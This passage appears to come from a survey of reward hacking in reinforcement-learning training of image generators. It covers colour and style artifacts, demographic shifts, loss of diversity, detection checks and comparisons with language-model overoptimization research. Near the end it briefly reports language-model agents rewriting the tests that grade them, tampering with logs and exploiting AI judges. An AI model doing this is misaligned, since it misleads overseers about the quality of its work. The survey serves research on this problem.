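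Gains were smaller on another benchmark, LLM4LLM, and perceived quality fell slightly for the 7B model trained on HPS and the detector. All three benchmarks use models as judges, and Hong and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained models. There is therefore good evidence that ArtifactReward corrects for flaws the other rewards miss, but weaker evidence of how much people would prefer the results.

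### Colour, light and style

Training on a preference model's reward often distorts colour and light first. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the flow model FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, the pictures became severely oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160, while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

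Other preference models leave different tints. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple tones and ImageReward overexposed areas.

These signs also depend on the starting model. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of a picture, and found that HPSv2 favoured bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore favoured dim light, few details and muted colour. PickScore suited BrushNet, whose pictures were already vibrant, and HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures were plain. A bias can therefore improve a model that errs in the opposite direction, at least for a while. A follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), again found biases in brightness, composition and colour.

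Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, collected pictures from the early, mild stage of collapse under each reward and had a VLM summarise the damage. Optimising for CLIP produced pixelated textures and blur, while HPS led to oversaturated colour, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes. They also tested two scorers from their earlier work. HP, a preference scorer, led to harsh edges and oversaturated colour transitions. ICT, which measures how much of the prompt appears in the picture, had the mildest effect, producing overly smooth pictures that lacked depth.

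A picture's style can also change. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures of animals riding bikes or washing dishes, nearly all the results became more cartoon-like, although style wasn't part of the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a drift towards anime when the prompt doesn't specify a photograph. FLUX.2 drifted the other way, towards photorealism, and began to garble text.

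Small details in the prompt may disappear even when the picture looks good. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example where HPSv3 scores a colour image above a correct black-and-white one, even though the prompt asks for black and white. A policy trained on HPSv3 to choose sampling settings learned to neglect such details. For most of the settings, its win rate rose when measured by HPSv3 but fell when measured by Gemini.

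A second preference model won't necessarily reveal these problems. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on HPSv2, its scores rose on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but its pictures looked oversaturated and its GenEval score fell from 62.9 to 59.3. Shen and colleagues found that DanceGRPO raised all four of their preference and aesthetic scores, but the share of pictures that annotators rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%.

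### People the prompt didn't ask for

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also found that its reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people. The image model then sometimes added people when the prompt didn't mention any.

A reward can also change how people already in a picture are portrayed. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise of individual pictures, without changing the image model's weights. When the reward was PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The pictures showed more skin, sexualised poses and nudity.

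Optimising HPS or ImageReward also changed the subjects' apparent race, even though the prompts didn't mention it. After optimisation, a classifier labelled the person as White in more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black subjects. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures first labelled female were later labelled male.

These experiments show which changes raise the scores, but not how often reinforcement learning has the same effect, because the search worked on one picture at a time. Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, and found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest. If training follows the same preferences, it could also make people look alike across a set of pictures.

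### Why the exploits arise

The best-supported explanation is that the scorer has a bias or blind spot and training amplifies it. Ba and colleagues found that each reward produced much the same artifacts under different training methods. Oversaturation under HPS, for instance, appears in policy-gradient training of both flow and autoregressive models, and also when Ba and colleagues backpropagate the reward through the last two denoising steps. Access to the reward's gradient may speed up the exploitation but isn't necessary for it.

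A better scorer should then damage the images less. Ma and colleagues tested this in the *HPSv3* paper by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 iterations on each of four preference models. Training with HPSv3 produced more natural colour, smoother light and fewer artifacts than training with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. This supports the explanation, though HPSv3's developers made the comparison themselves and based it on viewing example images.

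A scorer's accuracy on preference tests only roughly predicts whether it will fail. Ba and colleagues call CLIP and HPS weak because these scorers agree with human choices 60% and 73% of the time on their test data, against 88% for both ICT and HP. When they trained on all four together, HPS caused the first breakdown at step 200 and CLIP the next at step 600, while ICT and HP remained stable. CLIP should have failed before HPS if accuracy alone determined the order. The high figures for ICT and HP also come partly from a dataset that Ba and colleagues built.

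#### Small differences in score

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny score gaps between similar pictures into large advantages. They call this "illusory advantage". As evidence, they note that HPSv2's scores lie closer together than UnifiedReward's and that the HPSv2 run collapsed earlier.

In a more direct test, they kept UnifiedReward but replaced each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in its group that it outscored. The drift towards dark pictures became much weaker, and GenEval rose from 67.3 to 68.1. So the way training uses a score matters, even with the same scorer.

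However, the test doesn't confirm that tiny gaps between scores were the problem. After normalisation, scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do their win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Win rates do limit the credit for an outlier. With scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.90, the last picture has an advantage of 1.73 under the original scores and 1.34 under win rates. Perhaps unusually dark pictures were outliers of this kind.

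#### Training only the last steps

Shen and colleagues argue that gradient methods are prone to reward hacking because they train only the late denoising steps, which control colour and texture. Their own human ratings don't support this well. Their method, Direct-Align, can also train the early steps, but annotators rated only 5.9% of its pictures excellent for realism, compared with 8.2% for the untrained model and 8.3% for DRaFT-LV, which trains at the end of denoising.

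Realism improved sharply, to 38.9%, when they also changed the reward. Their full method scores each picture against two contrasting descriptions and subtracts one score from the other, which cancels much of what the scorer favours regardless of the prompt. The improvement suggests that the scorer's bias had reduced realism, although the descriptions also specified realism directly.

#### A different ceiling for each prompt

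Ba and colleagues also propose that training pushes every prompt towards the same target score, which some prompts can't reach with a good picture. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score varied considerably between prompts. A plain grey wall, for example, may need unnatural colours to score as high as a sunset.

The target in their formula can't cause the problem by itself. They write the usual loss as

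loss = C − weighted sum of rewards

where C is the shared target. A constant has no effect on the gradient, so changing C wouldn't change the training. What remains is the more general point that maximisation has no natural place to stop.

Their experiments also give little support to using a separate target for each prompt on its own. With a shared target, the best weighting of the four rewards produced pictures that beat the base model's on all four scores 13.4% of the time. Two simple methods with separate targets did so 13.7% and 10.8% of the time. Their full method reached 17.1%, but it also removes unstable rewards and matches pictures to targets differently.

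#### Habits from pretraining

Some drift may come from the base model. Black and colleagues suggest that their animals became cartoons because pictures of animals doing household chores are more often drawings than photographs in the pretraining data. Training on the prompt could then bring in the usual style along with the correct content. They also suggest, as an alternative, that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. They didn't test which explanation is right, but giving LLaVA photographs and drawings of the same scenes and comparing the scores could help settle it.

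### Spotting the problem early

The reward curve doesn't reliably show when the images are getting worse. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, it kept rising as the pictures deteriorated. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports that the curve levelled off or began to fluctuate, and that PickScore, which wasn't part of the reward, rose at first and then stalled or fell.

Ba and colleagues tested whether simple statistics could identify the reward responsible for hacking. They generated 50 images for one prompt at several points in a run where experts had seen hacking caused by HPS from step 200. At that step, the distributions of all four scores moved sharply away from a reference, so the shift didn't identify HPS as the cause. The average CLIP score also fell from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.159 at step 500. Ba and colleagues conclude that averages are unreliable, but a fall that large is at least a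 reason to look at the images.

Their alternative is to show a VLM the current pictures alongside examples of known failures. On 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time, and two open models 87.5% and 84.0%. A check every 100 steps costs about $0.015. The method works best for failures that someone has already collected, so a person still needs to look for new ones.

The table lists the main signs. For most of the checks, the base and trained models should generate images from the same prompts and seeds.

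| Visible sign | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Glaring or reddish colours, vertical stripes | HPSv2 | Compare average colour saturation with the base model's |
| Purple tint, or dim and muted pictures | PickScore | Compare average hue and brightness |
| Washed-out bright areas | ImageReward | Measure the share of nearly white pixels |
| Pictures that get steadily darker | UnifiedReward | Plot average brightness over training |
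| Pixelated texture and blur | CLIP | View the pictures at full size |
| One central object in a bare scene | An object detector or a prompt-matching judge | Use prompts that describe a detailed setting |
| Extra limbs, merged bodies, bent objects | No reward for intact structure | Ask a VLM about artifacts, and inspect hands and tools by eye |
| Writing that names the requested number or object | A VLM judge that reads text in the picture | Cover the writing and score the picture again |
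| Cartoon or anime style | The judge's bias or habits from pretraining | Score a photograph and a drawing of the same scene |
| Unrequested people, more bare skin, changed race or gender | Bias in a preference model | Use prompts for empty scenes, and compare people before and after training |
| Attractive pictures that miss small details | A preference model that favours looks, such as HPSv3 | Use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail |
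| Noise with no recognisable subject | A reward for file size, or training for too long | Look through earlier checkpoints |

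## Loss of variety among the images

Unlike most of the flaws described so far, a loss of variety shows up only when several pictures are compared, so someone who checks a trained model one picture at a time can miss it. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, drawn by Stable Diffusion XL from six seeds. After DRaFT training on PickScore, the same seeds give polished, high-scoring pictures with almost the same pose and background. The reward curve doesn't show this loss because the scorer rates each picture separately.

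A model can lose two kinds of variety. The first is variety among images made from different seeds for the same prompt, which matters to a user who asks for four drafts and gets nearly the same image each time. The second is variety across prompts, in style, faces, layout or lighting. A model might draw a castle in many settings but give it, and everything else it draws, the same glossy finish.

### How researchers measure it

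The usual way to measure variety for one prompt is to generate a set of images and average the distance between each pair. The distance often comes from DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. Another measure, the Vendi Score, estimates the effective number of different images in a set. All such measures need a quality score alongside them, since a set of broken images can also be varied.

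Some researchers instead measure how far the trained model's pictures have moved from the base model's. This distance can grow without any loss of variety, for example if training makes every picture brighter but leaves the differences between them intact. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a measure that ignores shifts shared by all the pictures and compares only how spread out each model's pictures are.

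For variety across prompts, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built DivGenBench, a benchmark with 800 prompts for each of four properties:

| Property | What the prompts ask for | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities, genders and features | Average similarity between faces, according to a face-recognition network (lower is better) |
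| Style | 27 styles of painting | How much of a collection of real paintings the pictures resemble, compared with a second set of real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one kind | One minus the average overlap in object positions between pictures for the same prompt |
| Tone | Levels of saturation, contrast and brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of the three |

The benchmark's prompts specify the variety required, so it partly tests whether a model follows instructions. A model that ignores "in the style of Rococo" loses points for style. Drawing the wrong number of objects can raise the layout score, because an object with no counterpart in the other picture counts as a difference.

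### How one look takes over

Suppose a model draws "a harbour" as a watercolour half the time and as a photograph half the time. The preference model gives the watercolours 0.60 on average and the photographs 0.50. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how the share w of each style changes during training:

rate of change of w = w · (average reward of the style − average reward of all pictures)

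At the start the average reward is 0.55, so watercolours gain and photographs lose. Solving the equation shows that the odds of a watercolour multiply by exp(0.60 − 0.50), or about 1.105, in each unit of training time:

| Training time | Watercolours | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The size of the gap affects only the speed. With a gap of 0.01, the same change takes ten times as long.

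GRPO can remove even this protection because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one picture in ten is a photograph, the rest are watercolours, and scores barely vary within each style, the photograph gets an advantage of −3 and each watercolour gets 0.33, however small the gap between the two styles' scores. In practice, scores also vary within a style, which weakens the effect of a small gap.

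By time 50, 85% of groups of 24 pictures contain no photograph, so training can rarely bring the style back. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a KL penalty has the same limitation. The penalty provides no signal about a style the policy has stopped drawing, because training estimates it from the policy's own pictures. Before that point, the penalty can still slow or stop the collapse, and removing it usually makes the collapse worse. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* explains that random starting noise does not guarantee variety either, because training can map many seeds to one image.

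Jena and colleagues prove that without any penalty, the policy with the highest average reward always draws the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. They conclude that collapse comes from maximising the reward, not from flaws in it. Chen and colleagues instead blame biases in the reward models. Both seem partly right. Even a perfect preference score would drive the model towards one picture if one picture scored highest, but the scorer's biases determine which picture that is. The proof matters less for rule-based rewards, such as counting objects, where many pictures earn full marks and the best policy could draw all of them.

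### Correcting the reward with D2-Align

Chen and colleagues use the term preference mode collapse for when training raises a model's preference score by making its images converge on a narrow look. They noticed that HPSv2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers those scores. Their method, D2-Align, corrects the score in a similar way, but with a learned list of numbers instead of an added word.

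HPSv2.1 scores a picture by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's embedding, e. In the first stage, D2-Align freezes the image model and learns a vector b. It replaces the prompt's embedding with

corrected e = (e − b) + 1.5 · [ (e + b) − (e − b) ]

The method also rescales e + b and e − b to unit length. Without this, the formula would simplify to e + 2b, and the correction would move every prompt in the same direction. Training finds the b that gives the frozen model's pictures the highest corrected score. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the image model trains on the corrected reward.

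Chen and colleagues tested the method on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. In the table, SRPO is Shen and colleagues' full method, which scores each picture against two contrasting descriptions.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
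| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward but lost three quarters of the base model's style coverage. D2-Align beat the base model on all four measures of variety and kept 58% of Flow-GRPO's gain in reward. It also raised ImageReward, which wasn't part of the training, from 1.67 to 1.77.

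The comparison isn't quite fair, because D2-Align updated the image model for only 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods ran for 300. SRPO also trained for 20 steps, and it too kept most of its variety. Adding the correction to DanceGRPO is a cleaner test, since it changes only the reward. Variety recovered fully, but less than a fifth of the gain in HPSv2.1 remained, and the ImageReward score was almost the same as the base model's. The correction may therefore work partly by making the base model's usual pictures score well, so that the model gains less by moving away from them.

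In a study with 20 human evaluators and 80 sets of pictures, the evaluators chose D2-Align as the best model for variety of tone 33.7% of the time, the base model 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. On 100 ordinary prompts, D2-Align was the overall favourite among the five models in 48.2% of choices.

### Adding variety to the reward

DiverseGRPO changes the reward more directly. It measures the DreamSim distances within a group of pictures for one prompt, sorts similar pictures into clusters, and gives each picture a bonus:

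bonus = 0.7 · √(pictures in the group / pictures in the cluster)

In the harbour example, the two styles balance when about 45% of the pictures are photographs. Below that share, the larger bonus for photographs outweighs their lower score. But the bonus doesn't depend on quality, so a broken picture that forms its own cluster in a group of 24 gets a bonus of 3.4, while the other 23 get about 0.7 each if they form a single cluster.

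The second part of DiverseGRPO concentrates the KL penalty on the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about two thirds of the variety among images. The usual KL penalty divides by the size of the added noise, so it is weakest in those steps. DiverseGRPO drops this division for the first four steps, which strengthens the penalty there, and removes the penalty from the rest.

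In three combinations of image model and reward, DiverseGRPO produced DreamSim distances 14% to 19% larger than Flow-GRPO trained without a KL penalty. PickScore was also 0.2% to 0.3% higher, so DiverseGRPO did not measurably lower the reward. Variety still fell during training, but more slowly than with Flow-GRPO.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* presents DRIFT, which also rewards each picture for differing from the rest of its group. To keep broken pictures from earning too much, it caps the bonus. It also draws twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones, which excludes outliers, and adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. The table shows results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

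| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5: DreamSim variety | Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: DreamSim variety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.748 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.376 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.550 | 0.401 | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.653 | 0.440 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.919 | 0.469 | 0.913 |

As measured by DreamSim, DRIFT recovered about half of the variety that GRPO lost on the older model and about a third on the newer one. DRIFT's training also used DreamSim, so other measures are a better test. On three of them, DRIFT recovered only 11% to 23% of the lost variety on the newer model.

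Surprisingly, DRIFT also reached a higher reward than GRPO, which optimizes only reward. Either the GRPO runs had not yet reached their highest possible reward, or variety helped DRIFT find better pictures. When the bonus is weighted too heavily, the reward rises more slowly. Generating the extra pictures also takes more computation.

The bonus probably changes which policy is best, although Liu, Li and colleagues offer a proof that it does not. Over a whole denoising path, the bonus adds up to the variety of the finished images, so a policy that generates different images gets a larger bonus. If the proof is correct, the best policy without a KL penalty would still generate a single image, and the bonus could only delay the collapse.

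### Bringing variety back at generation

Jena and colleagues change the sampler and leave the trained model as it is. Their method, annealed importance guidance, follows the base model in the early steps, which determine the composition, and gradually shifts to the trained model for the details. In their user study, this improved both variety and quality compared with DRaFT alone.

How much reward is lost depends on how long the sampler keeps using the base model, which the user can adjust for each image. By contrast, changing the weight of a KL penalty requires a new training run, which took 32 GPU hours per value in the experiments. The drawback is that the sampler needs both models.

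### Which faces remain

Preference rewards can also narrow the range of people a model depicts. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised the starting noise of single pictures and tracked the apparent race of the people shown. Pictures of White people almost always stayed White, while 89.2% of pictures of non-White people changed to White under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and DRaFT to train a small face-only model on PickScore. After three epochs, both models produced faces that were noticeably younger and more female, and that a classifier rated more attractive. A comparison of 1,000 seeds before and after the PickScore training showed that non-White faces often became White. The evidence covers only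 two fairly old image models and depends on classifiers that make mistakes. The attractiveness classifier, for example, agreed with human labels 81% of the time.

The scorers probably rate attractive faces higher because people do. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The effect was smaller when they were asked to rank by image quality instead of aesthetic preference. The researchers also edited 40 facial attributes separately. Of these, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of five preference models, including HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less weight on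 personal taste.

This preference can override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the model PixArt-α drew faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising the starting noise for HPSv2.1 raised the average to 0.87.

The direction of a gender shift depends on the reward and perhaps on the prompts. In 300 face pictures optimised for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward changed many pictures of women into pictures of men. However, their prompts described people at work, and reward scores for such prompts partly followed women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics.

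Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adjusting each score according to the face's predicted attractiveness. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09 and changed the scores only slightly. They calibrated the adjustment on 1,000 pictures from each image model. They didn't train a model on the adjusted reward, so its effect on training is unknown.

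A reward can also depend on a whole set of pictures. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a reward for statistical parity, which here means an even spread of skin tones. For each of 128 prompts, the model draws 16 pictures and a classifier sorts the people into four skin-tone categories. The reward is highest when each category contains four pictures. This counters only skew in skin tone, so age, gender and facial features can still become less varied. It also suits only prompts that leave skin tone open. DisCo, which the survey by Liu and colleagues covers, compares every pair of faces within a group picture and penalises those that look too similar.

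## What language-model research predicts, and where image models differ

Researchers measured overoptimization carefully in language models before they did in image models. The best-known result is a curve showing how far a developer can optimize a proxy reward before the true reward starts to fall. Image researchers often cite this curve, but only some of its assumptions hold for image models.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

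Plotting such a curve with human judges would take an enormous number of ratings, because every stage of training needs new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

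They optimised in two ways. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here PPO, changes the model itself. With both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell as the answers moved away from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves are

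best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The researchers fit a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly exploitation of the proxy cancels the gain. In best-of-N, the distance follows directly from the number of answers, since KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the first curve looks like this:

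| d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per prompt | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/2b = 2, which corresponds to drawing 147 answers. Drawing 22,000 takes 150 times as much compute and loses a quarter of that gain.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 7.4. The formula fails very close to the start, where it would make the reward rise infinitely steeply.

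Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to N = 60,000. The prediction was accurate, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller b and reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. In a test of only two language-model sizes, the larger model started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

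Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy settle closer to that model, so they compare its effect to early stopping. They warn that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings, and the Flow-GRPO paper disputes it for image models.

### Why more optimisation makes things worse

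Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Half of the gain in score is noise, but quality still rises with the score.

Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong about the kind of output that optimisation produces. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. A preference model trained on pairs in which the more colourful image usually won could fail in the same way.

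*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for problems with right and wrong answers. The outcome depends on which kind of answer is more common among the highest scores. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and both kinds are equally common. Most answers that score above 1 are right, but above 4 there are about 17 wrong answers for every right one. A developer who draws a few answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will probably get a right answer, but will probably get a wrong one after drawing thousands.

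*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward can rise and then fall, but it can also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. So although Gao and colleagues' curves describe their experiments well, a new scorer may behave differently.

### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

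largest gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, which limits how far the data can guide the policy. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of n random answers lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the policy can concentrate further on the answers the proxy scores highest, but the data is no longer enough to identify the best of them. The developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M.

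Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. These results clearly show diminishing returns but barely favour √(log M) over log M. The evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the two larger proxies.

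If the law also held for images, collecting more comparisons would raise the limit only slowly. HPSv3's dataset has over eight times as many comparisons as ImageReward's, but the law would allow only about 9% more gain. This is speculative, because Aouad and colleagues tested only text and used neither human labels nor reinforcement learning.

### Whether image models follow the same curve

No published study appears to have fitted such a curve to an image model. The closest best-of-N experiment is in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), which drew 16, 64 and 256 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, for each of five scorers, kept the highest-scoring image. These sample sizes correspond to values of d from about 1.4 to 2.1.

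When Kim and colleagues used BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, as the scorer, the chosen images got worse as N grew. The other scorers generally did better, although some of the images they chose at high N had partly hidden objects or looked less realistic. This fits the prediction that a weaker proxy fails sooner, since BLIP-2 ranked a correct image above an incorrect one about 61% of the time on prompts that combine two objects, compared with 79% for PickScore. But Kim and colleagues show the decline with example images and don't plot human ratings against N.

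The language experiments also suggest that larger reward models should lead to better results, and this prediction has some support for image models. *RewardDance* (2025) used reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and found that larger ones led to better images.

Several studies use a second scorer as a stand-in for the true reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports that PickScore stalls or falls late in training, which fits the curve. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), scores from other reward models also fall, or rise only slowly, as the training reward climbs. However, a second preference model can share the first one's biases, and the measured peak will then come later than the true one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own design, since their proxy and gold models may make correlated errors.

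The position of the peak probably also depends on the image model. When Jena and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at high values, and the KL setting that gave good pictures with Stable Diffusion XL didn't work for it. A curve from one model may therefore be of little use for deciding where to stop with another.

Best-of-N sampling would be the easiest way to measure the curve properly. Researchers could generate a thousand images per prompt once, select among them with a small proxy, and have people or a much stronger judge rate the selected images. They could calculate the KL distance from N, although *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit. Tied scores, which are common with an object detector, make the real distance smaller than the formula gives.

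In reinforcement learning on diffusion models, training code usually sums the KL divergence over the denoising steps, which measures the change in whole paths from noise to image. Two models can take different paths to similar images, so this sum can be larger than the KL divergence between their distributions of finished images.

### How closely the failures match

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group wordy answers with high-contrast image artifacts. Both are surface features that often accompany quality in the training data without causing it. Saturated colour fits this description, as do the over-sharpening and unnatural lighting that *NormGuard* (2026) attributes to training on PickScore or HPS.

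Wordy answers and oversaturated images have much the same cause, but wordiness is easier to control. A program can count words and subtract a penalty. Saturation is also easy to measure, but the right amount depends on the subject, since a sunset needs more of it than a foggy street. A reader can also skip the padding around a correct answer, whereas too much saturation spoils the whole picture.

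Flattery by language models is a weaker match for what image models do. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) found that training on HPSv3 produced appealing, human-centred images that missed details of the prompt. Like flattery, these images please the user at the expense of accuracy, but a flattering language model also adapts to the person, for example by agreeing with an opinion the user has just expressed. HPSv3 has no information about who wrote the prompt, so training on it can only favour what annotators liked on average. An attractive image that misses parts of the prompt is closer to a wrong answer given in a confident tone.

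Image models most resemble language models in how they fool graders. Some language models learn to write answers that exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, and an image model that Black and colleagues trained wrote a number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In both cases, the judge treats a claim in the output as evidence of the output's quality. Covering the writing in an image exposes the trick, but a misleading claim is harder to remove from an essay because the claims and the content are both text.

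In the survey's most serious category, language models working as agents rewrite the tests that grade them or tamper with logs. An image generator without tools can't do this, because it can influence its score only through the picture.

Image models may also have a failure that language models don't. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) argues that errors in the reward can't fully explain overworked detail and inconsistency between denoising steps. It attributes these problems partly to training, which pushes the model's velocities along whichever random noise directions happened to score well, without keeping them consistent with the smooth paths the model learned in pretraining. If so, even a perfect reward would leave some artifacts, and fixing them would require changing the training method.

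### Rewards that check only part of the result

Even checkable rewards for images, such as correct spelling, leave most of the picture unchecked. *GARDO* (2025) gives the example of Flow-GRPO, which increased a reward for readable text but lowered image quality.

A language model can exploit even a checkable reward, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. A developer who finds such a loophole can fix the tests, train a second model with them, and compare the two models to see what the cheating changed. Image researchers can rarely make such a clean comparison, because they can't write a complete test for a good picture.

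### Gradients that reach the pixels

A language model writes by choosing one discrete token at a time, so a reward's gradient can't pass through these choices in the ordinary way. A diffusion model produces continuous values, so methods such as DRaFT can use the gradient directly. Autoregressive image models also choose tokens, so they are closer to language models in this respect.

This matters for the overoptimization curve because KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not how well the movement targets the scorer. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes increase KL divergence without affecting either reward. A reward gradient provides the direction for such targeted changes.

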